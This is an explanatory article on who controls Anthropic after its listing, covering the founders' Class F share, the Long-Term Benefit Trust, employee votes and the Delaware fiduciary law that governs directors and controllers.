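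Since a merger needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, neither the founders nor the trust can sell the company alone. A sale of Anthropic would fail if the trust's directors wanted it and four founders disagreed, or if the founders wanted it and the trust's directors refused.

### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. The main condition for ending it is that fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic buys the share back for nothing, according to Libnanews, about 18 months after the group falls to two. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

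The test for founder control seems to have changed while Anthropic was preparing the listing. In September, The Information reported that control would last as long as three founders kept a minimum number of shares. According to Lichtenberg's later account, it depends on whether they have remained at the company. The later version suits founders who plan to give most of their shares away, and it prevents someone who has left from helping to direct the company for decades, as a former Palantir executive can.

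A departure rule has more force at Anthropic than at most founder-controlled companies, because the trust elects most of the directors who could dismiss a founder. If a dismissed founder no longer counts towards the minimum of three, the board could in principle end the founders' control by dismissing five of them. That would remove much of the company's leadership, and the founders might first try to win over enough employees to overrule the trust. The board could more believably threaten to dismiss one or two founders than five, but losing one or two would leave the Class F share in place.

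If the founders like their jobs, it could take a very long time for five of them to leave. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, expects the share to last long after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the end condition will have little effect on the decisions for which the founders say they need control.

Once the share is gone, Class A holders will decide general questions and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but they will not be able to replace those directors all at once. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. The trust will keep its right to elect a majority for as long as its own special share lasts. Even if that share had ended too, a bidder would need to win two annual elections to gain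 a majority on a board of seven split into groups of two, two and three, because one election would fill at most three seats.

### Anthropic's reasons and its warnings

Anthropic justifies the share partly by its belief that the founders are well placed to act as stewards of its mission and need protection from investors who want quicker profits. The rest of its case concerns takeovers, and The Standard linked the company's defences against them to its long-standing worry that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

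The seven founders hold about 22% of the Class A shares, enough to be a powerful bloc at a meeting where many investors don't vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* therefore slightly overstates their current position when it says that, without special votes, their economic stake would give them only a limited voice. After the 80% donation, though, they would hold only about 4.5%.

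The pledge also explains why ordinary supervoting shares would have suited the founders badly. Founders who want to give their money away and keep control need votes that do not depend on ownership. If the seven founders' shares carried ten votes each, they would have about 74% of the vote now. After the pledged donations, they would have about 32% if the donated shares dropped to one vote each on transfer, as most charters require.

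Preventing a takeover is a weaker explanation for the Class F share, because the trust already had the right to elect most of the board when Anthropic wrote its first draft prospectus. A hostile bidder who could not replace those directors could not take over the company's management. The Class F share adds a second barrier, which would matter if the trust failed or lost its power. It also protects the founders from the trust. Directors chosen by the trust might support a merger or charter change that the founders opposed, and without Class F the founders would need other shareholders' help to block it.

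Anthropic warned investors that Founder LLC, the individual founders and the trust have voting rights that do not depend on their economic stake, and that their interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News. It also warned that decisions made under this structure could reduce the value of the Class A shares. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they were misled, but give them no way to change a decision.

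### Whether seven people can check one another

The Straits Times contrasted Anthropic's plan, which spreads power beyond the chief executive to a close-knit group, with SpaceX, where Elon Musk has sole control. If Dario Amodei died, became ill or began to act erratically, the other six could direct the Class F share without him. He also has to persuade at least three of them to win a shareholder vote.

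How much protection this provides depends on how independently the members think. Suppose, as an invented example, that each founder has a 20% chance of misjudging an important question. If the seven decide independently, the chance that at least four are wrong is about 3%. If they all follow the chief executive, it is 20%, the same as with a single controller. It is still 20% if only three of the others always follow him, because those four votes are a majority.

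There are good reasons to doubt the members' independence. Two of the seven, the Amodeis, are brother and sister and hold the company's two most senior executive jobs. The other five work in the organisation those two run, so any of them who votes against the Amodeis inside the LLC is voting against the company's leaders. Observer noted that McCandlish reported directly to Daniela Amodei in November 2025. Departures could make the problem worse. With seven members, the siblings need two more votes to direct the share. If both stay, they would need only one more vote with five members, and with three they would have a majority on their own.

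However, the members are unusually secure for subordinates. Each has an equal vote and a fortune of around $21 billion, so none needs the salary. All seven have also shown that they will break with an employer over safety, by leaving OpenAI. Anthropic describes its culture as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking", which, if accurate, would make disagreement easier.

The founders left OpenAI together, and the group was still intact more than five years later. That might mean that they argue well in private and reach sound agreements, or it might equally mean that people who chose one another for their shared views seldom disagree about anything fundamental. A group like this offers decent protection against one member's recklessness or self-dealing, because the others can recognise it as a departure from their shared beliefs. It offers much less protection against a mistaken belief that all seven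 share, such as a wrong judgement that a new model is safe to release, because nobody would be inclined to object.

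## The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who choose most of Anthropic's directors, have some formal power to correct a mistake shared by all seven founders. They don't work for the company, and Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in it. But they act only through the directors they choose, and the founders can overrule them with enough help from employees.

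### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees hold property to serve a stated aim, which matches the public benefit in Anthropic's charter. In an ordinary trust, trustees instead hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse it.

The trust's property is a single share. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They added a special class of stock, Class T, to the standard public benefit corporation so that the trustees could elect directors. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. The merger did not affect the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole. The share has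 no claim on profits, no vote on general matters and no expiry date.

The trustees' task is broader than safety, and ignoring profit would depart from their role as much as considering only profit would. Anthropic told investors that the trust should help the company balance its goals as a public benefit corporation, which include shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's 2023 account of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, likewise described trustees who would weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

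### From one seat to four

Under the 2023 design, the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The increases depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic raised, but the trust was to elect a majority by 2027 at the latest. The board has since grown to seven seats, so a majority is now four.

Accounts differ on when the trust reached a majority because they use the dates of different events. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, traced the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026, under the charter Anthropic had as a private company. The trustees had fully used that right by 14 April, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Anthropic then announced that the trust's appointees were a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" when he reviewed whether the trust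 really elects most of the board, as Anthropic had promised.

The majority among sitting directors lasted less than two months. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held each seat on that date:

| Who elected the director | Seats | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
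| --- | --- | --- |
| Holders of common stock | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

With one seat empty, the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, Dario Amodei could therefore have won a board vote with the support of his sister and Razavi, even if all three trust appointees had opposed him.

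During those months Anthropic prepared its listing and asked shareholders to approve the founders' 50.1% share. The trust's directors may well have supported that share, and a full board might have made the same decision. Still, the trust had no working majority while the company was changing who would control it, and the trustees could have secured one by filling the seat.

The listing replaced the first two rows of the table with a single group of three directors, whom shareholders elect in the general vote. The founders' share decides those elections. The trust elects the other four directors, but one of them needs additional approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. If they could not get approval for a fourth candidate, the board could again divide three against three.

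### The trustees

The trust has places for five trustees, and four people held them when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Lichtenberg gave their backgrounds:

| Trustee | Background |
| --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and former adviser to Senator John McCain |
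| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a trustee since June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, a trustee since October 2026 |

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Each trustee serves a one-year term and can be reappointed any number of times. Investors cannot buy a place on the trust or campaign for one, which protects the trustees from investor pressure they are supposed to resist, but it also means outsiders cannot vote out a bad trustee. Each year the other trustees can drop a colleague who performs poorly, but they can also drop one who is unusually willing to confront the company.

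Anthropic has some influence over whom the trustees choose. Before making an appointment, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, Anthropic said that the trustees select new members in consultation with the company. Neither notice nor consultation gives Anthropic a veto, but the trustees need a good working relationship with its leaders, which gives them a reason to avoid candidates those leaders dislike.

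Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by October. Bernanke and Stubbs had both joined within the previous five months, so half the trustees were new when Anthropic went public. New trustees know less about the company's earlier promises and depend more on the company's own account of its work.

Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". A trustee gets no richer if the company releases a profitable model too early, which makes it easier to put safety first. But by Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality, a controller with no economic stake bears none of the company's losses, so even a small private benefit could outweigh a very large loss to shareholders. Such benefits might include prestige, or the chance to advance a cause the trustee cares about. Ordinary controllers have at least some money at risk, but the trustees don't, so investors have to rely on the trustees' judgement and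 reputation, and on the other limits on their power.

### From trustee to chief executive

The trust does not run the business or set its strategy, as Libnanews pointed out. Its trustees appoint directors and give advice. If they believed that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks, they would first have to persuade the directors they had chosen. If the other three directors defended him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for his dismissal.

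The trustees could then remove the director who refused and elect another. They would need to find a suitable person quickly, and they may struggle to do so, since Kreps's seat stayed empty for months. If the reluctant director held the seat with the extra approval requirement, the trustees might be unable to fill it. Removing the director would then leave three votes for dismissal and three against. The motion would fail on a tie, even though Amodei's conflict of interest would presumably prevent him from casting a deciding vote.

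Directors are also free to disagree with the trustees who chose them. Their duties are not to the trust, and a director who simply followed the trustees' instructions would fail to exercise independent judgement. The trustees can choose directors who share their concerns and replace those who disappoint them, but they can't decide how a director votes.

The trust's current appointees to the board have the experience to supervise a chief executive. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, and Liddell is a former White House official. The Standard reported that Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. The trust's appointees can therefore use the committee to question management about safety between elections, which probably matters more in an ordinary year than the power to dismiss anyone.

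To use any of these powers in time, the trustees need to know what the company is planning. The charter that loops examined entitles them to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. If Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company, the trustees would learn of it beforehand and could ask their directors to stop it. They could not veto the transfer themselves, so notice would be of little use if it came only a few days before and the board was evenly split.

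Anthropic can also make dangerous decisions without selling a model or changing owners. It might train a more capable system or relax a safeguard on an existing one. The trustees advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI, but their advice depends on what managers choose to show them and when. The directors have better access to the company, which is another reason an empty board seat matters.

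### How shareholders, founders and employees can override the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but had added this failsafe in case the new design went wrong. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained more board seats.

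According to reports before the listing, abolishing the trust required 85% of the shareholder vote, so holders of a little over 15% could have blocked it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that the new share class would give the founders their first extra voting power. If they held around 22% of the votes before then, as their ordinary shares would suggest, they could have stopped investors from abolishing the trust. To abolish it themselves, they would have needed the support of other shareholders with another 63% of the vote.

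This override was not in the company's charter. As loops found, the charter let Anthropic convert Class T into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. The power to overrule unwilling trustees must therefore have come from the separate agreement that set up the trust. Someone who read only the charter would have thought the trust much harder to remove than it was.

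The listing gave employees a formal role in such disputes. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic rights and carry votes on only a few special matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

Mowshowitz found that an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who has pledged 200,000 shares would have about ten times as many votes as one who has pledged 20,000, and an engineer who has pledged none would have hardly any, even if all three do the same job. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, but people who joined early and received large amounts of stock could account for most of the votes.

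This rule is defensible partly because employees who have pledged their shares gain less personally from a high share price, so they have less reason to overrule trustees who want to delay a profitable product. They also know more than most investors about the company's safety work. But they work for the founders, many joined because they trusted the founders' judgement, and some will want their chosen charities to receive as much money as possible. Employees who have not pledged any stock have almost no say, even if they think Anthropic has become reckless.

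Suppose the directors elected by the trust stopped the release of a model, and the founders thought those directors had misread the evidence. The founders could overrule the trust if enough employees agreed. Otherwise, they would have to accept the board's decision or persuade it to change its mind. Employees can therefore decide such a dispute, and the votes of those who have promised the most to charity carry the most weight.

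Staff can exert this kind of pressure without votes. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Class E gives Anthropic an orderly way to settle a similar dispute, and makes the likely result easier to predict. Trustees who expect to lose an override vote may back down before anyone calls one, and outsiders might never learn that they objected.

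Class E ends when the founders' Class F share ends. Once too few founders remain, the founders and employees can no longer combine to overrule the trust, and Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic from then on. If he is right, the trust will be stronger after most of the founders have left than during the years when its main task is to check them.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T itself, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as The Standard quoted from the filing. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But that person would choose most of the directors, and could pick people who gave the public benefit as little weight as the law allows.

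### Who can take the trustees to court

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on their own behalf, so someone else has to enforce it. The state's attorney general usually enforces a charitable trust, while the founding agreement can name the enforcers of other purpose trusts. According to the lawyers' description highlighted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2024), Anthropic can enforce its trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough.

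The clause is reasonable in itself, since trustees whom nobody could sue would be free to ignore their purpose. But the enforcers, Anthropic and its large investors, have little reason to complain that the trustees are too easy on the company. Anthropic's managers are unlikely to want to sue trustees for failing to restrain them. Large investors are more likely to object when the trustees' choices cost them money, and they would have an argument, because the trustees are supposed to weigh shareholders' interests.

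Amazon and Google could be among those investors, because each has owned a large part of Anthropic for years and the lawyers described the test in terms of equity, not votes. If their non-voting shares count, both companies could sue the trustees despite having no say in electing directors. The clause gives no such right to a member of the public harmed by one of Anthropic's models, or to an employee worried about safety who owns only a little stock. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore more likely to make the trustees cautious about restraining the company than about being lenient with it.

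### The critics' case and Anthropic's answer

In 2024, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. The company had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Part of this criticism is now out of date. The trustees have chosen directors, who briefly made up a majority of the board in 2026, and the prospectus confirms the trustees' right to four seats.

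His broader doubt is harder to dismiss. Appointing well-known executives to the board is not much of a test if the company is happy to have them. Better evidence would be a case where the trustees or their directors forced Anthropic to do something its leaders had resisted. Such a dispute might have happened in private, and the trustees might have got their way without a vote, but outsiders can't credit the trust for outcomes they don't know about.

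Mowshowitz objects instead that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its present membership supports this view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, yet none of the four trustees in October had made a career in it. The original trustees of 2023 included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, but he left in 2024 for a government post. The trust's three sitting directors in October were also better known for running large organisations than for studying AI.

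People without a technical background can still do much of the trustees' job. Choosing directors mostly means judging character, competence and independence, which Bernanke and Fontaine have had plenty of practice doing, and they can ask specialists for advice. Trustees like these should be able to recognise a chief executive who hides bad news or ignores the board. They are less likely to notice that an apparently careful safety assessment rests on a mistaken assumption, especially if the specialists they consult work for Anthropic. The founders might all share such an assumption, so at least one trustee with the knowledge to challenge them would be valuable. The fifth place was still vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

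Anthropic's fullest answer to its critics is still the argument it made in 2023. It called the trust an experiment and did not yet recommend the design to others. It argued that a trust nobody could change might lock in a serious mistake, while one that shareholders could easily change would fail when they most wanted to get round it. The rising supermajority was meant to balance those risks. This is a good argument for having some way to change the trust, but a less persuasive one for giving the founders a leading part in overruling it, because they are among the people the trust's directors supervise. Anthropic declined to comment for The Standard's October 2026 report on its governance.

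### Which documents are public

Before the listing, outsiders learned about the trust from Anthropic's own descriptions and from its charter, which Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware, where companies' charters are kept on file. Willison (2026) compared the versions and found that the 2021 charter committed the company to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with the long-term benefit of humanity. The change also affects the trustees, because their purpose follows the company's. The newer wording puts more weight on the distant future but gives them no clearer standard for judging a particular decision.

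The prospectus for the listing gives a much fuller account, describing the trust's board seats, the trustees' terms and the new share classes. Anthropic also filed its pre-listing charter as an exhibit. Investors can sue over a materially misleading prospectus, so its description carries more weight than one in a company blog post. But a summary leaves out details that may decide a dispute, such as how much notice the trustees receive or what happens if they miss a deadline.

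Those details belong in two contracts that were still private on 7 October. The Trust Agreement sets out how the trust works, including the override that does not appear in the charter. The trust also appears to be a party to a Voting Agreement, which loops thought might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. The charter sets how many directors the trustees may elect, but only the Voting Agreement could show whether they have already promised someone how they will use that right. Loops called on Anthropic to publish both contracts, arguing that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who governs it, and thought the listing might make them public. There may be good reasons to keep some terms confidential, such as trustees' personal details, but they would not justify withholding the rules on appointments and overrides.

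## What directors and controllers owe, and who can sue

Directors of a Delaware company owe the same duties no matter who elected them. Anthropic's shareholders can therefore sue the directors elected by the trust and those elected by the founders on the same grounds. To win, they generally have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith, not just that a decision lost money.

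### The ordinary rule

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors work for the benefit of shareholders. They can raise wages, give to charity or keep prices low, but these choices must eventually lead to some value for shareholders. Judges seldom check whether they do. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder produces evidence to the contrary, the decision stands if it had any rational business purpose, even if it turned out ruinous.

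Courts are stricter when directors have more reason to favour themselves:

| Standard of review | Typical case | What someone has to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business judgment | Strategy, products, hiring | The shareholder must show a conflict, a failure to get informed, or bad faith |
| Enhanced scrutiny | Takeover defences, sale of the company | The directors must show that they acted reasonably and for a proper purpose |
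| Entire fairness | A deal between the company and its own director or controller | The defendants must show that the deal was fair |

The choice of standard often decides the case, as it did in a dispute among the owners of the classified advertising site craigslist. Its founder, Craig Newmark, owned 42.6% of the company, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned 29%. The auction company eBay had acquired the remaining 28.4% in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. After eBay started a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster took three steps against eBay in January 2008.

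They staggered the elections to craigslist's three-member board. Until then, eBay could elect one director by putting all its votes behind a single candidate, which works only if several seats are open at once. They also had craigslist issue new shares to any shareholder who gave the company a right of first refusal on their existing shares. The two men accepted and eBay did not, so its stake fell to 24.9%, just below the 25% it needed to elect a director under the old system. They also adopted a poison pill, a plan that issues many cheap new shares if someone buys too large a stake. It prevented eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer.

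In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied a different standard to each of three measures that craigslist's two controlling shareholders had taken against eBay, a minority shareholder. The court upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule, because the law does not entitle a minority shareholder to a board seat and the two men made no money from the change. It reviewed the share issue for entire fairness, because the two men were on both sides of the transaction, and found it unfair. It struck down the poison pill under enhanced scrutiny.

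Newmark and Buckmaster said the poison pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to a company that would charge for more of the site. The judge admired their wish to serve communities but noted that they had made no serious attempt to show that the culture benefited shareholders. They had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, so he held that they had a duty to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

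The ruling did not force craigslist to charge for more advertisements. The judge pointed out that the two men could keep the business as it was while they held a majority. He also observed that free listings attracted the users whom employers and estate agents paid to reach. If the two men had defended free listings on that basis, a court would probably have deferred to them. Instead, they openly rejected shareholder value while using a poison pill, a defence that courts review strictly. The judge also found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay, so the case is weaker authority on corporate missions than its best-known line suggests.

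### Harm to shareholders' other investments

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, and one company can profit at the others' expense. Suppose an AI company releases a model that adds $10 billion to its own value but helps criminals do $100 billion of damage to other listed companies. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company gains $100 million on the AI company and loses $1 billion on the rest, so it would be better off if the directors withheld the model.

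James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty by suing Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors. He argued that they should consider their shareholders' whole portfolios, but the court dismissed the case in April 2024. Morris James' *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, et al* (2024) explains that Delaware uses a "single-firm model", in which directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company. According to the Dayton Daily News, the judge, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, found that McRitchie had shown only that some academics assumed the wider model and some investor groups would prefer it.

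Directors may still choose to reduce harm to outsiders if they can connect the choice to the company's own interests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes the result as unsurprising but warns that the opinion's broad wording could cast doubt on that freedom. An AI company's directors could usually make the connection easily, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The connection is harder to make if the harm is diffuse or if nobody could trace it to the company.

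### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, so they don't need a business reason for every concession to the public. At Anthropic, those affected could include the companies that criminals attack in the example above. Its directors therefore have to consider some harms that Meta's directors can ignore.

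The statute does not say how much weight directors must give each interest they balance. A board could accept a large loss to prevent a small risk, or accept a larger risk because the revenue would pay for safety research. Section 365(b) makes either choice hard to challenge. A director satisfies the duties to shareholders and the company if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

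Under the same subsection, directors owe members of the public no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or the company's effect on them. Directors have to consider these people, but only shareholders can sue directors for failing to do so. Attorneys general had a larger role at OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it.

Shareholders also need a minimum holding. Section 367 requires those who sue over the balance to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, the calculation is

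$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

Anthropic has about 13 billion shares, so 2% would be about 260 million, worth $21.6 billion at the same price. The listing therefore cut the minimum by a factor of more than 10,000. The number of shares needed varies with the share price, and was about 22,500 at the 20 November close of $88.91. Small investors can combine their holdings to reach the minimum. The statute refers to outstanding shares and does not require that they carry votes, so Amazon and Google could presumably sue over the balance with their non-voting shares.

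Shareholders can also struggle to find out how the board struck the balance. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to them at least every two years on its objectives, its standards for measuring progress and its results, but the board sets those objectives and standards itself. The PBC need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it, and the law requires no independent audit, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* pointed out.

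A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority shareholder vote for this in 2020, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher bar, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to win the shareholder vote. The board would also have to agree, so the trust's directors could block the change.

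### The first court ruling on PBC directors

It was unclear how judges would apply these rules until July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The dispute concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 it was short of cash, and its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by 31 January. One day before the deadline, two of its lenders, which also owned about 25% of its shares, offered $20 million in new financing. In return they wanted the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share; investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. If the lenders converted everything, they would own about 85% of the company.

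MPower's board appointed a committee of three independent directors to handle the financing. The committee hired its own advisers and looked for other offers. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyer also recommended. The committee approved the financing without one. Shareholders with about 30% of the company then sued, and the judge dismissed the case before trial.

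In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after the 1986 case that established it. The judge held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they can't balance three interests while putting one of them first. He then found that the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome section 365(b). They admitted that the committee was disinterested, and though they complained that it had not searched the market thoroughly, they said nothing about what the committee knew of the public benefit or the people affected. The judge read the requirement of "ordinary, sound judgment" as a test for waste, which means giving something away for practically nothing, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

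The judge suggested that, even under a stricter standard, shareholders would have to show that directors had unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Taken literally, this could protect a board that studied the likely revenue carefully and never asked about safety. He may not have intended that result, since the complaint before him concerned only the financial side. A later court could reasonably hold that a board ignorant of any one interest cannot balance it against the others.

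In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues at Wilson Sonsini concluded that a PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is informed, disinterested and rational. The firm represented Anthropic in its listing. Gibson Dunn was more cautious. The shareholders in *Drakes Landing* had conceded a great deal and had not asked to inspect the company's records before suing. A better-prepared complaint might succeed, and Delaware's Supreme Court has not yet considered the question.

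### Delaying a model or releasing it too soon

Suppose tests suggest that a new Anthropic model could help attackers disable power grids, and the board delays it for six months, losing $10 billion in revenue. A shareholder with 24,100 shares could sue, but would almost certainly lose if the directors had read the test results, considered the lost revenue and had no personal stake in the delay. According to CNA, Anthropic warned investors that its board might not favour shareholders when the three interests conflict.

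The directors of an ordinary company would probably win too, by arguing that a disaster would hurt shareholders more than a delay. PBC status matters if the delay is bad for shareholders even in the long run, because Anthropic's directors could admit this and say they acted for the public's sake. The craigslist case shows why directors of an ordinary company should be careful about admitting the same thing.

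Suppose the board releases the model early to increase revenue, despite warnings from its safety staff. A person harmed by the model has no claim against the directors for balancing the interests badly. That person might be able to sue the company under ordinary liability law, but only after being injured. An employee who objects has no claim as an employee, but could sue as a shareholder if they held enough Anthropic stock, alone or combined with colleagues' stock, to reach $2 million.

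Other shareholders can sue too, but they have little reason to if the release is profitable. They are more likely to sue if an accident follows and the share price falls. They would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or acting in bad faith. The safety staff's warnings could help their case if the directors never read them. If the directors read the warnings, discussed them for an afternoon and went ahead anyway, section 365(b) would probably protect the directors.

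The most obvious conflict is financial. Dario Amodei's roughly 242 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so he stands to gain far more from a successful release than most people who face its risks. But under section 365(c), owning stock does not alone give a director a conflict in a decision about a release unless it would in an ordinary company. Courts usually treat stock ownership as a reason to trust a director, because a rise in the share price benefits all shareholders.

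Even a successful lawsuit might cost the directors nothing. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance without a conflict of interest is neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter says otherwise. A court could still order the company to change course. But to order the release of a delayed model, a judge would have to decide that it was safe, which Delaware judges would be very reluctant to do. An order about a model that customers already use might come too late.

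Shareholders can also claim that directors ignored clear warnings about a critical risk. This is an old type of claim that does not depend on PBC law or its minimum shareholding. It is hard to prove because shareholders must show bad faith, but it gives directors a reason to keep safety on the agenda, probably the strongest that shareholder litigation provides.

### When controllers owe duties of their own

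Controllers can harm other shareholders without sitting on the board, so Delaware law gives them duties too. Neither Newmark nor Buckmaster alone had a majority of craigslist, but they had agreed to vote together and could elect most of the board, so the court treated them as a single control group. Anthropic's founders vote through a company they organised for the purpose, and a court would probably treat them the same way.

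The trust might also qualify as a controller because it elects four of the seven directors. But Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reported that one of the four needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, so a court might decide the trust has the right to choose only three.

Controllers normally have no duty to give up their position or to vote as other shareholders would like. Eddie Lampert, the controller in *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), did more than vote no. The retailer's directors were planning a liquidation that he thought would harm the company, so he removed some of them and changed the bylaws to stop the liquidation. He then bought out the other shareholders in 2019 for $3.21 a share.

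The court held that a controller who uses votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Young Conaway's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024) explains that this duty is lower than a director's because directors must actively promote the company's interests. If the vote impairs the rights of directors or minority shareholders, the controller must also pass a form of enhanced scrutiny. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Controllers May Owe Fiduciary Duties*, this requires the controller to show good faith, a legitimate objective, reasonable grounds for thinking action necessary, and a reasonable choice of means.

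Lampert passed this test. He acted lawfully in removing the directors and changing the bylaws, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Delaware Court of Chancery* (2024). But the buyout failed the entire fairness test, and the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded the other shareholders more than $18 million, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Stockholder Conduct Did Not Breach Fiduciary Duties* (2024) reported. A later opinion shows that by March 2025 the court had not entered the final judgment Lampert needed to appeal.

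Under this approach, four Anthropic founders could reject a merger or a shareholder's safety proposal for any reason they liked, because rejecting it preserves the status quo. They would have to be more careful about using the Class F share to remove a director or rewrite the bylaws. Overruling the trust with the employees' help would presumably also count as changing the status quo. The founders could say they were protecting Anthropic's mission, and a court would probably accept that as a legitimate objective for a PBC. They would still need to show that overruling the trust was a reasonable way to protect it.

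The founders could not rely on section 365(b) for this, because it covers decisions by directors. Gibson Dunn noted that *Drakes Landing* left claims against controllers undecided. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore have more protection when they vote as directors than as members of Founder LLC. The other five founders are not directors, so only their position as controllers matters when they vote.

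### Conflicted deals after SB 21

Suppose Anthropic wants to buy a start-up that one of its founders partly owns. If a controller was on the other side of such a deal, Delaware courts used to apply a strict standard called entire fairness, unless both an independent committee and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders had approved the deal. A 2024 ruling involving Match Group confirmed that this applied to all controller deals, not just buyouts.

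Delaware's legislature relaxed the rule in March 2025 with SB 21. For most deals with a controller, approval by either an informed committee of disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders is now enough. A controller who wants to take the company private still needs both. If the parties follow the procedure, they are protected from damages and court orders such as injunctions, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains. Controllers also no longer owe damages for carelessness alone, which greatly weakens the gross negligence part of *Sears Hometown*.

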